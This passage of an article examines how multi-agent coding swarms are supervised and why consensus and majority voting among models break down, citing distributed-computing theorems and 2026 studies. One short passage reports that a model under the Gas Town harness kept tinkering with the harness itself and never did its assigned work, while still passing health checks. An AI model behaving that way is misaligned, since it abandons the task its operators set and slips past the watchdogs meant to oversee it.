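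In Caucus, a system that Meiklejohn built, a second agent reviews the pull request and sends it back until it approves or the system reaches a limit on rounds. Before each new attempt at the code, the harness fetches the latest comments from GitHub, so the coding agent doesn't depend on its memory of them. If a worker dies, Caucus stops with an error instead of replacing it as an Erlang supervisor would, because a new worker wouldn't have the context from earlier rounds. Meiklejohn acknowledges that the system probably relies too much on the reviewer's approval.

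### Restart limits in agent systems

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs (2026)* examined 70 agent systems and found that those in which a model decides each next step commonly had no formal limit on recovery attempts. Some kept retrying a failing approach, and others gave up after a temporary error. The paper proposes responding to failures in a fixed order, first retrying, then repairing the plan, then making a new one.

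Symphony waits 10 seconds before retrying after the first failure and doubles the delay each time, up to five minutes. Its retry rules don't limit the number of attempts, so an agent that fails immediately could restart almost 300 times a day until somebody changes the ticket's status. Wactorz also keeps trying, with delays that grow to an hour. Its developers reason that most outages end, and that an agent that had given up would stay down until someone noticed. Retrying indefinitely makes sense for a broken network connection, but it wastes tokens if the agent misreads its task every time.

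Zhu's design follows OTP more closely. It uses all three restart strategies. If an agent exceeds its limit, the problem goes to a lead agent, then to reviewers and finally to a person. Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests but makes no general claim about performance.

### What has been built and measured?

Turn borrows Erlang's linked processes, so an agent receives a message when a linked agent exits. Turn can also save an agent's context, memory, mailbox and place in the program. With 5,000 memory entries, saving and restoring an agent took less than 7 milliseconds and lost nothing. But none of Kizito's five experiments tests whether a supervisor can get a task finished after an agent is stopped during real work.

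In *Springdrift*, Brady (2026) reports on a longer test of agents that run as supervised processes on Erlang's runtime. The system operated on 19 of the test's 23 days, and the supervisors handled 714 model timeouts (about 38 per operating day) and several agent crashes without human help. If one of an agent's tools fails, the system also attaches a warning to that agent's result. Brady calls the evidence anecdotal because it comes from one installation with one user. The timeout count also doesn't show how often the agents' work was correct.

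OpenAI wrote the first public version of Symphony in Elixir, which runs on Erlang's runtime. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that some teams merged 500% more pull requests in the first three weeks. OpenAI sells the agent that Symphony runs, and the figure doesn't show how much restarting contributed.

Symphony's developer also ran a stress test in which one agent kept filing feature requests for a small to-do app and others carried them out. Symphony handled the load and kept the agents running, but they constantly broke each other's work and got stuck on merge conflicts. The developer calls the result "total chaos". The project lacked the engineering setup the agents needed to work together.

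Gas Town uses a model for part of its supervision, because a simple program can't tell whether an agent is stuck or thinking. Every three minutes, a program starts an agent called Boot. Its context is empty each time, so old conversations can't confuse it. Boot checks on Deacon, a long-running agent that monitors the others and regularly records the time in a file. Boot does nothing if the last entry is less than five minutes old, and tries to wake Deacon if it is more than 15 minutes old.

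Before Gas Town kills a session, a simple program asks the agent up to three times to reply with the word "ALIVE", waiting one, two and then four minutes. A healthy agent might miss the deadline because it is busy with a long command, and a badly confused one might still reply immediately. The documentation for this procedure gives no figures for how often it rescues agents or kills healthy ones.

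By May 2026, Yegge had moved all work from Gas Town to a successor (Yegge, 2026, *Welcome to Gas City*). In August, Willison (2026) quoted Yegge's account that Gas Town had worked well up to Claude Opus 4.6 but "fell apart at the seams" with Opus 4.7, which kept fiddling with Gas Town itself and never got down to real work. An agent that behaves this way is still running and can answer a health check, so a watchdog would not restart it.

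## Do the limits on consensus apply to coding agents?

Two distributed computing theorems from the 1980s limit what a group can agree on when some of its members stop or misbehave. In *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* (kirancodes.me, 2026), the verification researcher Kiran Gopinathan argued that these limits apply to swarms and that more capable models can't remove them. Gopinathan was answering colleagues who see little point in building coordination tools when one can "just wait a few months" for better models.

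### From an ambiguous request to a consensus problem

The argument has five steps:

1. A request in ordinary language, such as "an app to track recipes", is ambiguous, so many different programs would satisfy it.
2. A plan divides the work, and each agent writes one part.
3. The parts have to belong to the same program. If one agent picks a network library that returns its results through callbacks, the agent that joins the parts has to build around that choice.
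4. The agents therefore have to settle on one program among many while they work at the same time, which is a consensus problem.
5. The proven limits on consensus don't depend on how intelligent the participants are, so they hold for every future model.

Gopinathan also writes this as a formula. Let Φ(P) be the set of all programs that satisfy the prompt P, and let φ₁ to φₙ be the parts that n agents write. The swarm succeeds if

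there is a φ in Φ(P) such that every φᵢ refines φ

which means that every part is consistent with one and the same program. Suppose one agent stores a recipe's ingredients per serving, and another writes a shopping list that reads them as amounts for the whole dish. Either convention would make an acceptable app. With both in the same app, a cook who expects four people buys a quarter of the food.

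### When one agent may stop

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process may stop without warning. The proof assumes that the processes are deterministic, so the same state and message always lead to the same next step. Messages and computations can take any amount of time, and the processes have no synchronized clocks and so can't use timeouts, which means they can't tell a dead process from a slow one. The network, however, delivers every message exactly once.

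Suppose agents A, B and C vote on how to store ingredient amounts. A votes for amounts per serving, B votes for amounts for the whole dish, and no vote arrives from C. If C has crashed and A and B wait for its vote, they will wait forever. They could break the tie in favour of "per serving", but C may only be slow. It may have voted for the whole dish, received B's vote, counted a majority of two and started work. The group would then have made two different decisions.

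The general proof has two parts. First, there is always a starting situation from which either result is still possible. Second, from any undecided situation, delaying messages in a suitable way leads to another undecided one. Repeating the second step produces a run that never reaches a decision, even though every message eventually arrives and no process fails. The possibility of a crash is enough, because it means the processes cannot wait to hear from everyone.

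In Gopinathan's version, a group can't be sure of reaching consensus "in bounded time". The original result is stronger, since it shows that the group may never decide at all, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

Gopinathan argues that coding agents meet the conditions for these limits. An agent can put off reading a message indefinitely, and agents crash or hang in commands that never finish. Both observations agree with the experiments on messages and restarts. But the harness has a clock and can insert a message into an agent's context or stop an agent that doesn't respond.

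In 1988, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* that processes can reach consensus even if the limit on delays is unknown, or if a known limit holds only from some unknown moment on. In their protocols, a process proposes a value and decides on it only after enough others have confirmed that they have switched to it, so no other value can win later. Two working processes never decide differently, however long the delays last, and the group reaches a decision once the delays stay within the limit. The protocols need 2t + 1 processes to survive t crashes, so three agents can survive one crash and five can survive two.

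Dwork and colleagues warn against the cruder method of choosing a time limit and treating every slower process as failed. If the limit is too short, the system may soon mark every process as failed, and a process that is marked as failed but still running can make a conflicting decision. Fencing tokens protect against the same danger when a lease expires too early.

Randomness offers a second way around the limit. Fischer and colleagues suggest requiring only that processes reach a decision with probability 1, and cite a protocol that Michael Ben-Or published in 1983. In that protocol, processes that see no clear majority flip coins and vote again. If three agents each flip a fair coin, all three coins match a quarter of the time. The probability that they have not matched after twenty rounds is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. No fixed number of rounds guarantees a match, but the probability that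 the coins never match is zero.

Language models usually choose their words at random too, but their conversations aren't a randomized protocol unless the models also follow exact rules. Ben-Or's processes have rules for when to keep a value, when to flip a coin and when to stop. Cursor's planners had no such rules when they kept reversing each other's changes.

Swarms can also avoid the problem by fixing the answer in advance, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. Fischer and colleagues require that both results be possible, because otherwise the processes could always choose 0. In a software project, if somebody foresees the question, a written rule that ingredients are always per serving can settle it before any agent starts, and the agents don't need to exchange any messages.

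### When agents misunderstand

The second theorem concerns members that keep running but send false information. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. They proved that reaching agreement despite f traitors requires more than 3f generals. (Gopinathan writes n > 3f + 1, which would require five generals for one traitor, but four are enough.) The limit holds even if every message arrives, its recipient knows who sent it, and everyone notices when a message is missing.

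Three members can't guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a planner tells worker 1 to store amounts per serving, and worker 2 reports that the planner told it to store amounts for the whole dish. Either the planner gave two different orders or worker 2 is misreporting its order, and worker 1 can't determine which. With a fourth member, the workers could take a majority vote on what the planner said.

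The difficulty comes from members who can tell different members different things and misreport what they heard. Lamport and colleagues show that if messages carry signatures nobody can forge, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. This result depends on known limits on how long messages take. Under the partial synchrony that Dwork and colleagues studied, a system needs at least 3t + 1 processes to tolerate t faulty ones, even with signed messages.

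Gopinathan counts an agent that misunderstands the prompt as a traitor, and concludes that consensus is impossible if more than (n − 1)/3 agents misunderstand. This doesn't follow, because that limit assumes traitors can tell different agents different things, and an agent that has misread a request will usually give everyone the same wrong answer. If five agents vote openly on the storage convention and two have misread the request, the other three outvote them. The formula for traitors would require seven agents to tolerate those two.

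For most swarms, however, the formula is too optimistic. Loyal generals can ignore a traitor because they all make the same decision. When a hundred agents each write a different part of a program, one agent's misreading may break the whole program, and there is no majority that has written that part correctly. Gopinathan partly concedes this, noting that the analogy begins to fail at voting because there are so many possible programs.

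### What a central repository leaves open

Sharing a Git repository lets agents avoid many of the disagreements that these theorems describe. All agents see the same order of commits, and worker 1 can read the planner's instructions in a file instead of relying on worker 2 to relay them. But all the agents have to wait if the repository's server stops.

Gopinathan expected this objection and replies that a repository or a supervisor only imposes one way of handling concurrency. Once a design has entered the shared code, agents that built on a different design have to redo their work or lose it. That is true, and the experiments with merging show that this can create a lot of extra work. But the extra work doesn't make agreement impossible, and neither theorem measures how much of it there will be.

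Agents must still agree on what values mean. Two agents can read the same commits and interpret "flour: 200" differently. The theorems assume values that processes can compare, such as 0 and 1, and don't address whether two agents mean the same thing by a value. Lamport and colleagues also wanted their generals to avoid bad plans, but did not attempt to define a bad plan.

Gopinathan recommends tests and other outside checks, which turn a misunderstanding into a failure closer to a crash. When an agent's code fails a test, the agent can detect that something is wrong and revise its interpretation. Surviving detectable failures also takes fewer processes. Under partial synchrony, a group needs five processes to survive two crashes and seven to survive two traitors.

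A test that enters a recipe for four and checks the shopping list would catch the mistake with the ingredients, but somebody first has to think of that test and decide what the right amount is. If each agent tests only its own part, based on its own reading, both sets of tests pass despite the mistake.

### Do language models reach agreement when they could?

Theorems describe what the best possible protocol can achieve, and agents that only talk to each other may do much worse. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a very easy problem. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and all of them had to agree on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. In each round, every agent sent its proposal and a short justification to all the others, then voted on whether to stop. A game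 ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most failed groups ran out of time rather than agreeing on an invalid number. Removing a warning that some agents might be malicious raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, from 59.1% to 75.4%.

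No impossibility theorem explains these failures, because messages arrived on schedule and no agent crashed. A program could have solved the problem in one round by having every agent adopt the smallest number.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) put part of such a program around the agents. Fifteen honest agents had to agree on a number while saboteurs tried to prevent agreement by proposing very high or very low ones. Before an honest agent saw the proposals, a filter sorted them and removed the highest and lowest few. In one set of ten games with two saboteurs, the honest agents agreed once without the filter and all ten times with it. Even with no saboteurs, the filter raised agreement from 60% to 100%.

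Both experiments used small models, and the larger ones that swarms use may need less help. The filter also requires proposals that can be ordered from lowest to highest, which is possible for prices but not for database designs. Anand and Pappas's saboteurs didn't know about the filter, and ones that proposed moderate numbers might have got past it.

### Why copies of one model are poor voters

Swarms can use voting for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a change contains a bug. Suppose three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least two of them are:

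3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8% when their mistakes are independent, but leaves it at 10% when they always make the same mistakes. Three copies of one model with the same prompt are probably closer to the second case, because they have the same training and tend to read an ambiguous sentence the same way.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If two reviewers have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

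p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

They measured ρ with 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At these correlations, 16.6% of mistakes would get past both reviewers in the earlier Cursor example if the reviewers came from the same family, and 14.5% if they came from different families, instead of 9%.

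Mixing model families therefore helps little. In the experiment, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs, and with another classifier the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so picking accurate reviewers matters more than picking unrelated ones.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check misses the error if both accept only the false statement.

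Voting between programs dates from the 1970s and is called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program, and the output most versions agree on is used. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed a first screening were then run on a million random inputs.

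Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many versions made the same geometry mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Programs in different languages and from different companies' agents made this mistake. Other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification.

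Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. However, one bad version had 10,469 failures, more than half the total for all single versions. About a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, and these groups averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419. Voting thus removed the bad version's errors but not the shared mistake where two of the three versions had it.

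Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. A vote among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all five versions came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as those of the maximum allowed size. Some of the overlap may occur because certain tests are harder for every model.

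Larger panels of different models have similar trouble. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations fits a story. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth from the average correlation φ between their errors:

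k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the first set of questions φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar test with fifteen models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

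| Questions | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences, first set | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Inference between sentences, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing an explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The comparison slightly favours the single model, because we know which model is best only after marking the answers. Still, neither a vote nor any other method that picks one of the members' answers can help when every member is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A whole pool failed on 7.9% of coding tasks.

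### Would better models remove the limits?

Gopinathan's best reply to the objections holds even if misunderstandings don't count as Byzantine faults. He accepts that people already ship software written by swarms and that the theorems have well-known workarounds, but points out that builders are choosing among these workarounds without realizing they are making a choice. Each workaround has a drawback. A timeout will sometimes replace a healthy agent, a randomized protocol has no fixed deadline, and a central repository discards some work. Even a very capable agent can't tell from silence alone whether another agent has crashed or is still working. Gopinathan writes that smarter agents "may shrink the constants in our algorithms" but can't remove the bounds.

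This is right about the choices, but many failures in today's swarms happen under conditions where the limits clearly allow consensus, and there the model's ability matters a great deal. In the number game without saboteurs, Qwen3-14B reached agreement in 67.4% of games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models to see how often they make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. This agreement was higher between more accurate models. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models' failures differed more from those of other models, but copies of the same strong model still failed together. A swarm of better models should be wrong less often,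 but when it is wrong, its members may be more likely to agree, which leaves the harness with no disagreement to detect.
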